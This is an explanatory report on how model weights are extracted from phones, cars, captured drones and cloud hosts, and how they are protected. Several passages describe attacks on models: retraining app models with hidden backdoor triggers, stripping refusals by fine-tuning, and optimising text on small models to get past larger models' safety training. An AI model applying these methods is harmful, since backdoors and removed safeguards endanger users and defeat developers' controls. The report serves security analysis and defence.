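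| Retrained with a hidden pattern | 91.2% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement over DeepPayload came from retraining, since a plain white square worked almost as well as the hidden pattern. The pattern's main advantage is that people do not notice it in the image. The experiment also shows that some small models from ordinary apps can be retrained as well as read.

Both backdoor studies were laboratory experiments. To harm anyone, an attacker would have to get the altered model onto a victim's phone, for example by persuading the victim to install a changed copy of the app. The same attacker could also add ordinary malicious code, which requires no access to the model, but a backdoor in the model may be harder to find. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged none of them. They had changed only the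 model, while most antivirus programs look for suspicious code.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a short code, or hash, for each photo and compare it with the hashes of known images. Apple used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a photo, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

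According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), NeuralHash calculated a photo's 96-bit hash in two steps. First, a neural network turned the photo into a list of numbers, which represented a point in a space with many dimensions. The second step divided this space with 96 planes and recorded a 1 or a 0 for each plane, depending on which side the point lay.

Apple had already shipped the network for its CSAM photo scanner in iOS 14.3, where a person using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it under obfuscated names. According to iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021), Ygvar exported the network to the ONNX format and rebuilt the rest of the system. The copy was portable, but small rounding differences accumulated over more than 200 layers, so its hashes could differ by a few bits from those on an iPhone. Different iPhones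 also produced slightly different hashes.

Ygvar published the work around 18 August. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that within hours someone else claimed a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. By 24 August, *Some links related to Apple's NeuralHash algorithm, as it was reverse engineered* (Pluimers, 2021) listed a public tool for making an image match a chosen hash. Finding a match by random guessing would take about 2⁹⁵ attempts, but an attacker who has the network's gradients can change an image step by step until its hash matches.

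Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes two ways to misuse an extracted model. In evasion, someone alters a forbidden image so that its hash no longer matches any on the system's list. In forgery, someone makes a harmless picture match a hash on the list and sends it to an innocent person, hoping the system will report the recipient.

Apple replied that Ygvar's version was not the one it would use. Apple also had several protections against forgery. The list of hashes was secret, although anyone who had a listed image could calculate its hash. Matching images would go through a second, secret perceptual hash on Apple's servers, and people would review whatever remained. Roboflow, a company that makes image recognition tools, ran the colliding pair through CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, which easily told them apart. This suggests that a second check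 could work if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. Enough forged matches could still overwhelm the reviewers.

The protections did not address evasion, but nobody needed an extracted model to evade the system. Apple planned to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could avoid the check by turning off uploads. Educated Guesswork concluded that the collision changed little, and pointed out that hiding the algorithm better would have undermined Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system.

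Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had been dropped. The collisions were probably not the only reason, since critics had also warned that governments could demand searches for other kinds of image. Although the network came from a product in use, the scanning system never went into operation, so nobody was falsely reported because of the attacks.

### Recovering training data

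Weights can contain traces of their training data. An attacker can look for these traces with model inversion, which uses gradients to adjust an input, such as an image, until the model gives a chosen answer with high confidence. The resulting image may resemble a particular person if the answer is that person's name, but it reveals little private information if the answer is a general category such as "tulip".

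Of the eleven methods Huang and colleagues tested, an inversion method had the highest success rate, at 40%. But they used it to make models misjudge images and did not measure whether it recovered training data. Zhao and colleagues list inferring sensitive data among the uses of copied models, though their survey is mainly about imitation.

The risk depends on whose data the developer used. A phone thief might learn something about the owner from a model tailored to the owner's behaviour, like the one in the app described earlier.

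### Removing safeguards by retraining

A language model may refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, or because separate software filters its inputs and outputs. An attacker who extracts the model can run it without the filters. The trained refusals remain, but the attacker can remove them by retraining the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

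People already retrain openly published models to stop them refusing requests, and the resulting versions are easy to find online. The evidence is weaker for models extracted from devices. The users who copied Gemini Nano from Chrome did not manage to convert it for training, and the app models that Wei and colleagues retrained were small image classifiers.

Even a successful extraction would add to the danger only if the closed model could do something harmful that open ones cannot.

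### Preparing attacks on a larger relative

A company may put a small model on phones and keep a larger one from the same family on its servers. An attacker who extracts the small model could use its gradients to develop deceptive inputs in private, then try only the best ones on the larger model. The company would see a few queries instead of thousands, which makes the preparation hard to detect.

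An attacker can use a small model extracted from a phone to develop attacks on its larger relative only if inputs that deceive the small model also deceive the large one. Results from image models are mixed. Huang and colleagues had more success when the two models were more alike, but the similar public models in Zhou and colleagues' test were poor substitutes. Deng and colleagues found that attacks developed on an unquantized model transferred poorly to quantized ones. A phone model differs from its larger relative in size and often in precision, so the attacker cannot count on success.

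Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that text optimised on small, freely downloadable language models could also get past the safety training of several larger hosted ones. Success rates varied widely between companies, and developers have since changed their models and defences. An extracted phone model that was distilled from a hosted model may be a better starting point for attacking it than an open model, because it has learned to give similar answers, but it does not share the larger model's weights. To measure the extra risk, researchers would have to compare attacks prepared on the extracted model with attacks prepared on an open model of the same size.

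### Recorded crime

Zhao and colleagues present a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a striking example of what extracted models make possible, but they do not identify any model whose weights the criminals had extracted. Criminals can obtain the recordings and software needed to imitate a voice without stealing anyone's weights.

The survey also connects cheap copying of chatbots with WormGPT and FraudGPT, language models offered for illegal uses. The copying it describes is imitation of a chatbot's behavior, not extraction of its weights. Neither example shows that keeping weights secret on devices would have prevented a crime.

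## Vehicles, robots and weapons that can be captured

Physical capture means taking a machine without its operator's consent, as when a thief carries off a delivery robot or an army picks up an enemy drone that failed to explode. Unlike a phone's owner, a captor does not need the machine to keep working, so a state laboratory can destroy several while learning how to open the next one.

Distance, tunnels or jamming can cut a machine's connection at any moment, so the developer cannot rely on a server to withhold weights or approve each run.

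Experiments on driving computers from scrapped cars are good evidence of what a captor could do. The buyer owns the computer lawfully, so this is not capture, but the chips inside are no better protected against a lawful buyer than against a thief.

### Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response

Tamper resistance, such as hard resin over a circuit board, makes interference slow or difficult. Tamper evidence leaves a trace, such as a broken seal, which the owner can check when a rented robot comes back but not when a drone is captured. Tamper response automatically erases a device's secrets when the device detects interference.

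A device with tamper response needs sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires around the circuit or detectors for light, temperature or supply voltage. A small battery keeps them working while the machine is off. If the mesh breaks or a reading leaves its permitted range, a circuit overwrites the key that decrypts the weights. It overwrites the key rather than the weights because erasing 32 bytes takes almost no time, while erasing gigabytes takes seconds or minutes, during which the captor may cut the power.

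Ordinary deletion is much weaker, because a computer usually just marks the space as free. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes a Washington Post account of a lawsuit in which Tesla claimed that data about a crash could not be found. A hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the data from the car's driving computer and within minutes found key data marked for deletion.

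Erasure can fail if the battery runs flat and leaves the key unguarded in permanent memory, or if the captor gets in by a method the sensors do not detect. It can also happen by mistake, since a hard landing, severe cold or a repair may look like an attack. A car that erased its keys after every violent impact could destroy the recordings that crash investigators need.

### Tesla's driving computer

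Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, runs on a computer inside the car. At the December 2023 congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed how they had broken into that computer. They used voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply. This can make the chip skip an instruction, corrupt data or bypass a security check, according to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026).

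The attack gave the researchers full control of the system, according to *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), CCC's summary of the talk. They could copy any code and user data, and they extracted the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers. The summary does not list model weights among what they recovered. They needed the circuit board and the skill to modify it, but not a government laboratory. Press reports put the cost of their tools at about 600 euros.

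In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues went on to attack the version of the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. They had to remove more components from the board, but the attack was mostly the same and met no new defences. In a test on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded (about 0.5%), which at 33 attempts per second is roughly one success every six seconds. A low success rate gives little protection when an attacker can restart the computer without limit. Locking the chip after repeated failed starts would stop the attacker, but it might also disable a car with a faulty power supply.

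This version protects the weights in several steps:

1. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form.
2. Tesla's server sends the weight key separately, encrypted so that a small safety processor in the driving computer can open it.
3. The safety processor checks Tesla's signature, decrypts the weight key, encrypts it again under a key that belongs to the chip, and stores it.
4. When the car needs the model, the safety processor decrypts the weights in secure memory belonging to the neural processor. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

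The weakness is in the third step, because the decrypted weight key is temporarily held in the safety processor's memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the secrets an attacker can extract, while the chip's own keys seem to be safe. They advise manufacturers to keep keys in special slots, which let software use a key without reading it.

An attacker could then decrypt the downloaded weights with the weight key, but the researchers do not report decrypting any.

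Other researchers had also used voltage glitching to defeat the entire boot security of an Nvidia chip that Tesla used in an older generation of its driving computers. Nvidia also sold that chip on a board in its Jetson range of small computers, which many robots and drones contain. No one seems to have published an extraction of a model from a commercial robot, so the evidence for robots is indirect.

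The Berlin researchers see a drawback to strong protection. It keeps competitors away from the code and models, but it also keeps accident investigators and privacy researchers away from camera recordings and other data. They expect independent analysis to become harder.

### Captured drones in Ukraine

Reports from the war in Ukraine often mention AI chips found in wrecked drones. Such a chip shows that the drone could have run a model, but to recover a working model, analysts have to copy it from the drone, run the copy and check that it gives sensible answers.

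Most of the published findings concern hardware. In June 2025, Ukraine's defence intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian strike drone that it said could find and select targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that the V2U used a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies a Jetson module in the Lancet-3. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported that a cruise missile contained a Jetson Orin made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

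The largest count, in Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), covers 705 processors, memory units and sensors relevant to AI from Russian unmanned systems. More than half are from American companies. The count includes no AI models.

A captured drone's parts alone may not show how it chose its targets. Bondar cites Ukrainian analysis that V2U drones lacked the communication equipment an operator would need to control them. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile network. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone.

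The best-documented examination of a module followed an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone aimed at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson Orin was not encrypted. Investigators could view the terrain images it used to stay on course, and said they could tell from its code what kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Other drones of this type failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

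None of these accounts reports that anyone copied the weights or ran the model on another computer, though Ukraine would have good reason not to announce it. A list of target categories can be stored in a program's code, so reading it does not show that anyone extracted the weights. But a drone with no antenna has to carry its weights, and if nothing on the module was encrypted, investigators could probably have copied them too. The case is therefore strong evidence that a captor could have extracted the model.

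Encryption was available, since Jetson boards let manufacturers burn keys into the chip. The Molniya's origins may explain why its makers did not use it. According to Bondar, volunteers and civilian engineers first built the design in garage workshops, before the state paid for mass production. The makers may also have expected the warhead to destroy the computer, a crude tamper response that fails whenever the warhead does not go off.

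### What a captured recognition model tells an enemy

Even the list of categories a drone's model recognizes is useful to defenders. If they know it includes propane tanks, they can try to disguise the tanks. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around such tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. No published measurement shows whether this works.

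An adversary with a working copy of the model could test it on photographs of their own vehicles, covered and uncovered, from many angles and in different weather, to see which ones it fails to detect. With the weights, they could also calculate patterns that fool it, as attackers have done with phone apps, though a pattern on a vehicle has to work at a distance, in motion and in bad light.

A captured copy of the model would also show where it was weak from the start. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that a drone can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easily, because little else looks like them, but would struggle to identify civilian vehicles carrying soldiers. An army can guess this without capturing anything, but it could measure the error rates by testing the model. The equipment the model recognised well would also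 hint at what the developer had photographs of.

This knowledge loses value when the other side retrains its models. Bondar describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that retrains recognition models near the front on images from the user's own drones. Its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, had a record of promising more than it delivered, so it is unclear how well the product works. Retraining may not remove old weaknesses, particularly if the developer keeps most of the old training data.

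An adversary may also be able to obtain a military model from a civilian product. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, mentioned an AI function called "Ira". Bondar found a similar name, IRRA, in descriptions of the manufacturer's civilian drones, and infers that both kinds of drone run the same software. If she is right, the weapon's security depends partly on who can buy or steal the civilian drones. However, the similar names are weak evidence, and the drones could run the same software with different weights.

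### American rules on capture

The US military has had a formal policy on protecting captured or exported weapons since at least 1999. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last changed in 2020), defines anti-tamper as engineering intended "to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, roughly the parts of a system that give American forces a technical advantage. Anti-tamper is meant to hinder opponents who want to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. A captured recognition model could help an opponent do all three, although the directive does not mention AI models.

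Under the directive, officials choose protections according to the harm a loss would do, the exposure they expect and the cost, so not every weapon must have tamper response. People independent of a weapons programme must evaluate its protection, and officials must confirm that it meets the requirements before any export. The GAO, which audits government for Congress, reported in 2004 that programme managers had difficulty identifying critical technologies. Models may make this harder, since retraining after the evaluation can change what a weapon reveals.

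U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), enacted in December, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems the department acquires. The section's definition of the protected technology includes "model weights". The framework must cover theft, unintended exposure and tampering, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems will have to follow it once the department adds it to its purchasing rules. The section has no specific provision for machines lost in battle.

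Later proposals focus on reporting. S. 4656, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, counts theft or unauthorised acquisition of weights as an incident, but it covers only contractors that supply frontier models. It would probably not cover a small recognition model in a cheap drone.

### A drone that must recognise targets without a link

Suppose a cheap drone carries a camera, a small computer and a model that recognises two kinds of vehicle. It has to fly without a radio link, and its developer expects some drones to land intact on the enemy's side.

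The developer can encrypt a drone's weights in storage and have the crew load the key just before launch into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and its battery breaks off, the key and the decrypted weights in working memory disappear without any sensor having to detect the crash. But a power interruption of a fraction of a second during the flight also erases them, and the drone then restarts unable to recognise its targets. The device that loads the keys also becomes worth capturing.

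A drone captured with its power on still has the key to its model weights in memory. The developer can add a timer that overwrites the key and the decrypted weights after, say, 40 minutes. The captor then loses both when the time is up, or immediately if he cuts the power, unless he can stop the timer or copy the memory first. But a strong headwind or a delayed launch can cause the timer to erase a working drone's key before it arrives.

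Expiry by place, in which the drone erases the key when it leaves a permitted area, is less reliable because it depends on an accurate position. Jamming can block satellite navigation, and false signals can place the drone outside the area when it is still inside, which would let an enemy disable it from a distance. False signals could also make a captured drone keep the key by placing it inside the area. Navigation by camera avoids radio interference but can go wrong where fighting has changed the terrain.

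Developers can also make a model less valuable to capture. Someone who captures a model trained to recognize only the two kinds of vehicle needed for one mission learns nothing from it about the developer's other targets. But the model will be of little use if the crew meets something else. The developer also has to train, test and distribute more models, and a tired crew could load the wrong one.

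An adversary needs only one surviving copy to get the model, so erasure has to be extremely reliable. If each drone erases its secrets with probability *p*, and *n* drones come down intact, the chance that the model can be recovered from at least one is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

| Erasure works | 10 intact drones | 50 intact drones | 200 intact drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
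| 99% of the time | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% of the time | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The formula assumes that the failures are independent and that all the drones carry the same model. A design flaw would make many of them fail together, and a captor who found it could exploit it in every drone captured later.

More sensitive triggers would raise *p*, but they would also erase the key by mistake more often. If that happened on 2% of flights, 20 of every 1,000 drones would arrive unable to recognise anything. If the developer replaces the model every few weeks, losing those flights could easily do more harm than losing the model.

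## Frontier weights hosted by cloud partners

A cloud company would lose more by stealing a model it hosts than an army would by stealing one from a captured drone, but the hosted model is usually worth far more. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) accept the risk because the large cloud companies have the chips to run the models and already store data for many business customers.

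elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to partner with all three of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. These chips have different security features, and a thief needs to steal only the copy that is easiest to reach.

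### Custody in four questions

Custody is the arrangement that settles who stores the weights, who holds the keys and who may use either. Four questions describe it:

- Who stores the file?
- Who holds the key that decrypts it?
- Who operates the machine that runs the model?
- Who may use the model, and for what?

Custody means control of a particular copy of the weights, which a developer can lack even though it owns the model. Access to the model's answers doesn't give a customer custody either. A bank that sends questions to Claude through Amazon has neither the weights file nor its encryption key.

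A contract gives a company permission to use a model, but what the company is able to do depends on whether it stores the file, holds the key and operates the machine. A host that does all three can copy the weights even if its contract forbids it.

It can be hard to tell who holds the key to encrypted weights, because anyone who can use it to decrypt them counts as a holder for the purposes of custody. Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights with a cloud company and keeps the key in the same company's key service, under an account that only the developer may use. Both companies hold the key, because the cloud company runs the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that the cloud company could bypass the account's rules and decrypt the weights.

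### Who has custody of which model

The table covers the main public cases. "Documented" means one of the companies involved has described the arrangement, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the service works.

| Arrangement | Stores the file | Holds the key | Operates the machine | May use the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Probably Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's customers, through the service | Documented, except the key |
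| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Not public | Google | Google's customers, through the service | Storage and operation inferred |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, at its launch | Anthropic | Not public | Anthropic, possibly on rented machines | Microsoft's customers, through the service | Documented, except the key |
| OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers | Documented, except the key |
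| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Probably Amazon | Not public | Probably Amazon | Amazon's customers, through the service | Availability documented, the rest inferred |
| Gemini in Apple's data centres | Apple | Not reported | Apple | Apple, including to train smaller models | Reported from one unnamed person |
| Apple's largest 2026 model in Google's cloud | Google's data centres | Not public | Google runs the hardware, Apple controls the software | Apple, for its users | Documented, except storage and the key |

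Bedrock is Amazon's service for using other companies' models. Amazon's documentation describes a separate "model deployment account", often called an escrow account, for each model provider in each region. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the providers cannot access them. When a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies it into the account together with the software that runs it.

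This arrangement prevents Anthropic from reading the prompts of Amazon's customers, but it does not keep the weights from Amazon. Unlike an ordinary escrow agent, Amazon is not neutral, because it sells access to Claude, has invested in Anthropic and develops competing models. Because Anthropic can't enter the account, it also depends largely on Amazon to notice a theft.

Microsoft has broader rights to OpenAI's models than a host needs. Under the agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products, including the model weights, until 2032. Microsoft would therefore not be stealing the weights if it copied them for a permitted purpose. OpenAI also offers models through Amazon Bedrock, but no comparable rights for Amazon seem to be public.

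Microsoft's arrangement with Anthropic looked different at its launch in November 2025. Anthropic's documentation described Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A cloud company can thus offer a model without having custody of it. However, Anthropic also rents computers from Microsoft, so its "own infrastructure" could include computers in Microsoft's data centers.

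### Apple and Google

Apple's arrangements with Google put weights in both companies' data centres. In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own facilities and, according to a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, could use it to produce smaller models (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Neither company seems to have confirmed this.

If the report is right, Apple has almost complete custody of a model owned by Google, a rival. Using it to train smaller models is distillation with the owner's permission, and Apple can draw on more than the model's answers. Some of the smaller models may then run on phones, whose owners have no agreement with Google.

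Other reports describe different terms. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of press coverage, cites Bloomberg for a price of $1 billion a year and the Financial Times for the deal being a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. It gives the Gemini model's size as 1.2 trillion weights, which would take up 1.2 TB at 8 bits each. The Information reported that some Siri questions would go to a licensed version of Gemini in Google's cloud.

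Under an ordinary cloud contract, Google would keep the weights, while the access reported in March would give them to Apple. Both accounts could be true if they concern different models or different stages of the deal.

Apple says that its largest model of 2026, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, and that the company built the whole family of models with Google. Its other server models were built for Apple's own chips. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), Apple had never before run Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling users' requests confidentially, outside its own data centres.

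It is unclear who the weights of AFM 3 Cloud Pro need protection from. Google owns the building and the machines that host it, but it also helped develop the model and may already know much of what the weights would reveal. Apple's published security measures concern its users' requests, which neither company is supposed to see.

### How attested key release works

Attested key release is the main technical way to let a host run a model without being able to read its weights. A key service hands over the decryption key only after secure hardware has shown which program it is running. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, describe a design for this approach.

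The design involves three parties that do not trust one another. The developer wants to hide the weights, the customer wants to hide the questions and answers, and the host wants to prove that it can see neither. A system can hide the weights without hiding the questions and answers, and vice versa.

As on a phone, the developer encrypts the weights with a model key, *M*, and wraps *M* under a second key. Here the second key stays in the key service instead of in a chip. The host can store the encrypted weights and the wrapped key but can read neither. To start the model, the system goes through these steps:

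1. The host loads the encrypted file and starts an agreed program inside the secure hardware. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the secure hardware.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. The program sends this statement and the wrapped key to the key service.
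4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program. It then unwraps *M*, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts *M* with the private key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The host carries all these messages, so it could record a genuine statement and present it again later. The key service would then encrypt *M* with the public key in the old statement, but the host could not decrypt the reply because the matching private key existed only inside the program that made the statement.

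The agreed program is a general loader that can run many models, and its code is not secret. It must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because the host could find them by studying it. All parties should be able to read the source code and check that the program does not send the weights anywhere.

They also have to check that the finished program matches that code. A host that builds the program alone could add a function that copies the weights. One solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program. The developer and the host can then each build the program and compare the results.

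A key service gives the developer more control than a key already stored on a phone, because it can withhold the key from a new copy of the model or from a version of the program found to have a flaw. If the service still releases the key to the flawed version, an attacker can start that version and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. Withholding the key does not stop a program that is already running with the decrypted weights. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to start.

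### Who controls the key service

Where the key service runs determines who else could decrypt the weights.

| Location | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The host's standard key service, under the developer's account | The host, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account | The rules for releasing the key are easy to change |
| A machine that the developer controls | Someone inside the developer's organisation, or an intruder there | The developer has to build a secure service and check attestation correctly |
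| Secure hardware alongside the model | Someone who can defeat the secure hardware | Some secure hardware has no permanent storage in which to keep a key |

The host's standard service is the most convenient, but it undermines the purpose of the design. An intruder with the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the rule that limits decryption to the approved program, and decrypt the weights without attacking the secure hardware.

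Moving the key service to the developer's own machine takes that power away from the host, but the secure hardware must then reach the service over an outside network. Keeping the key inside the secure hardware removes the need for that connection and also protects the weights from the developer's own staff. The protection from staff can matter if they are among the likely thieves, but it works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy from training.

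### Extending protection to accelerators

A server's accelerators need protection too, as a phone's do. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own secure hardware, so the main processor can send them encrypted weights or pass on a file that only the accelerator can decrypt.

If an accelerator does not support confidential computing, the system can attach it to the main processor's protected area and block other programs from using it. The weights then travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this method is not completely secure. According to elsiejang1, Google's TPUs, which are among the chips that run Claude, did not yet support confidential computing. A developer that uses several types of chip may therefore be unable to offer the same protection on all of them.

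Another problem is that large models do not fit on one accelerator. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 1 TB, so it needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate values, and the 2025 paper does not cover the security of the connections between them.

It is unclear how much of this design protects Claude at Anthropic's partners. Anthropic names the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference, but presents the work as ongoing research. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* gives a more concrete version of attested key release, in which the developer supplies encrypted weights and a hardened virtual machine, and the host runs both without being able to read the model.

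### RAND's security levels and physical attacks

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, based on the strongest attackers each level should withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

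For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. The secure hardware must resist physical attacks and must create and store the key that encrypts the weights, and experts must have audited the program inside it. Of the three locations in the table above, only secure hardware alongside the model meets the condition on keys.

Current servers do not reliably meet the condition on physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from the protected memory of up-to-date Intel and AMD servers. It required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The secrets included a key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestation statements, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected. A key service that accepts the false statement will release the weight key. The researchers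 also showed that false statements could defeat Nvidia's protection for accelerators. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks, side channels and a dishonest administrator of the key service among the threats its design does not cover. Confidential computing therefore protects weights well against a host's administrators working remotely, but much less well against someone at the host who can open the server.

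### Apple's additions

Some of Apple's precautions in Google's cloud would make such attacks harder. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that combines secure hardware from Nvidia and Intel with Google's Titan chip. Intel's hardware protects a whole virtual machine, and Titan checks the server's software as it starts.

Any component that could leak users' data if compromised is attested by chips from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole only Intel's signing key could not forge the whole attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent list of every Google machine in the system. It can add entries but cannot quietly delete them, so a false attestation from an unlisted machine should fail. These measures protect less against an attack on a listed machine.

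Apple does not rely on secure hardware alone to keep out an administrator with privileged access to the server. It treats all the software on the machine, from the firmware to the application, as something that could leak data, and plans to publish every program for inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the part of the server outside the protected virtual machine.

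The system keeps its attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the software that reads users' requests would not immediately expose the keys.

In this system, the user's phone checks the software that will receive a request and releases the request only if Apple has approved that software, much as a key service releases a model key only to an approved program. The same machines could also protect weights from Google if the release of the weight key depended on the same checks, but Apple has described no such arrangement. The protection of requests was itself incomplete at first, because Apple planned to phase in the measures during a preview in summer 2026.

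### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, a critic argued publicly that hosting Claude with cloud partners broke Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. The argument has three premises:

1. Anthropic had promised to make these models highly protected against most attackers, and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
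2. The weights were in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A team at one of these companies, with the support of a senior executive, could obtain the unencrypted weights from a machine running Claude.

The critic concluded that Anthropic was not keeping its promise, because a promise to protect the weights against a group is broken if that group could steal them, even if it never tries. The critic estimated only about a 6% chance that at least one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Others thought even this was far too high, since the theft would be a serious crime and could do the company more harm than good.

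Anthropic's policy covered copies held by partners. It required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. But the policy excluded some attackers, including about ten non-state organisations with state-level resources and the ability to exploit unknown flaws. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly be among them. The critic replied that a host would not need unknown flaws to attack, because it already has the machines.

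The critic inferred where the weights were located from the many regions in which customers could use Claude. The inference is strong for Amazon, whose documentation describes the copies it holds. It is weaker for Microsoft, because Anthropic said it ran Claude in Foundry on its own infrastructure.

A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that someone with physical access to a server cannot necessarily read the data on it. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators cannot read customers' data, and an outside security company reviewed the design and found no gap in this claim. A critic answered that a team with unlimited physical access has many other ways to get at the data, and that Anthropic's own paper recommends protections that data centres do not usually have.

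Both points can be right, because a server can shut out every administrator and still be vulnerable to someone who takes it apart. TEE.fail supports the critic on this, although it did not test a machine running Claude. Amazon's guards, cameras and records might still catch a thief, unless the executive behind the theft could get around them. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published enough to settle the question.

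### Anthropic's replies and the word "insider"

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic had a lower standard for partners, but he did not explain how the protections would stop a host's own executives.

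Another Anthropic employee replied that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. A 14 May 2025 update to the policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two replies are compatible because a standard can apply everywhere and still exclude certain attackers.

The critic and the Anthropic employee then disagreed about whether people at a cloud company count as insiders. The critic took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, and had found nobody outside the company who read it differently. The policy mentioned "internal employees". The Anthropic employee preferred a broader meaning, common in security work, that covers anyone to whom an organisation has given access, including people at its suppliers.

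The difference affects how much the promise covers. The critic had expected the exclusion to apply to 50 to 100 people, but estimated that under the broader meaning it would apply to 2,000 to 3,000. The employee said he had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had it. He did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

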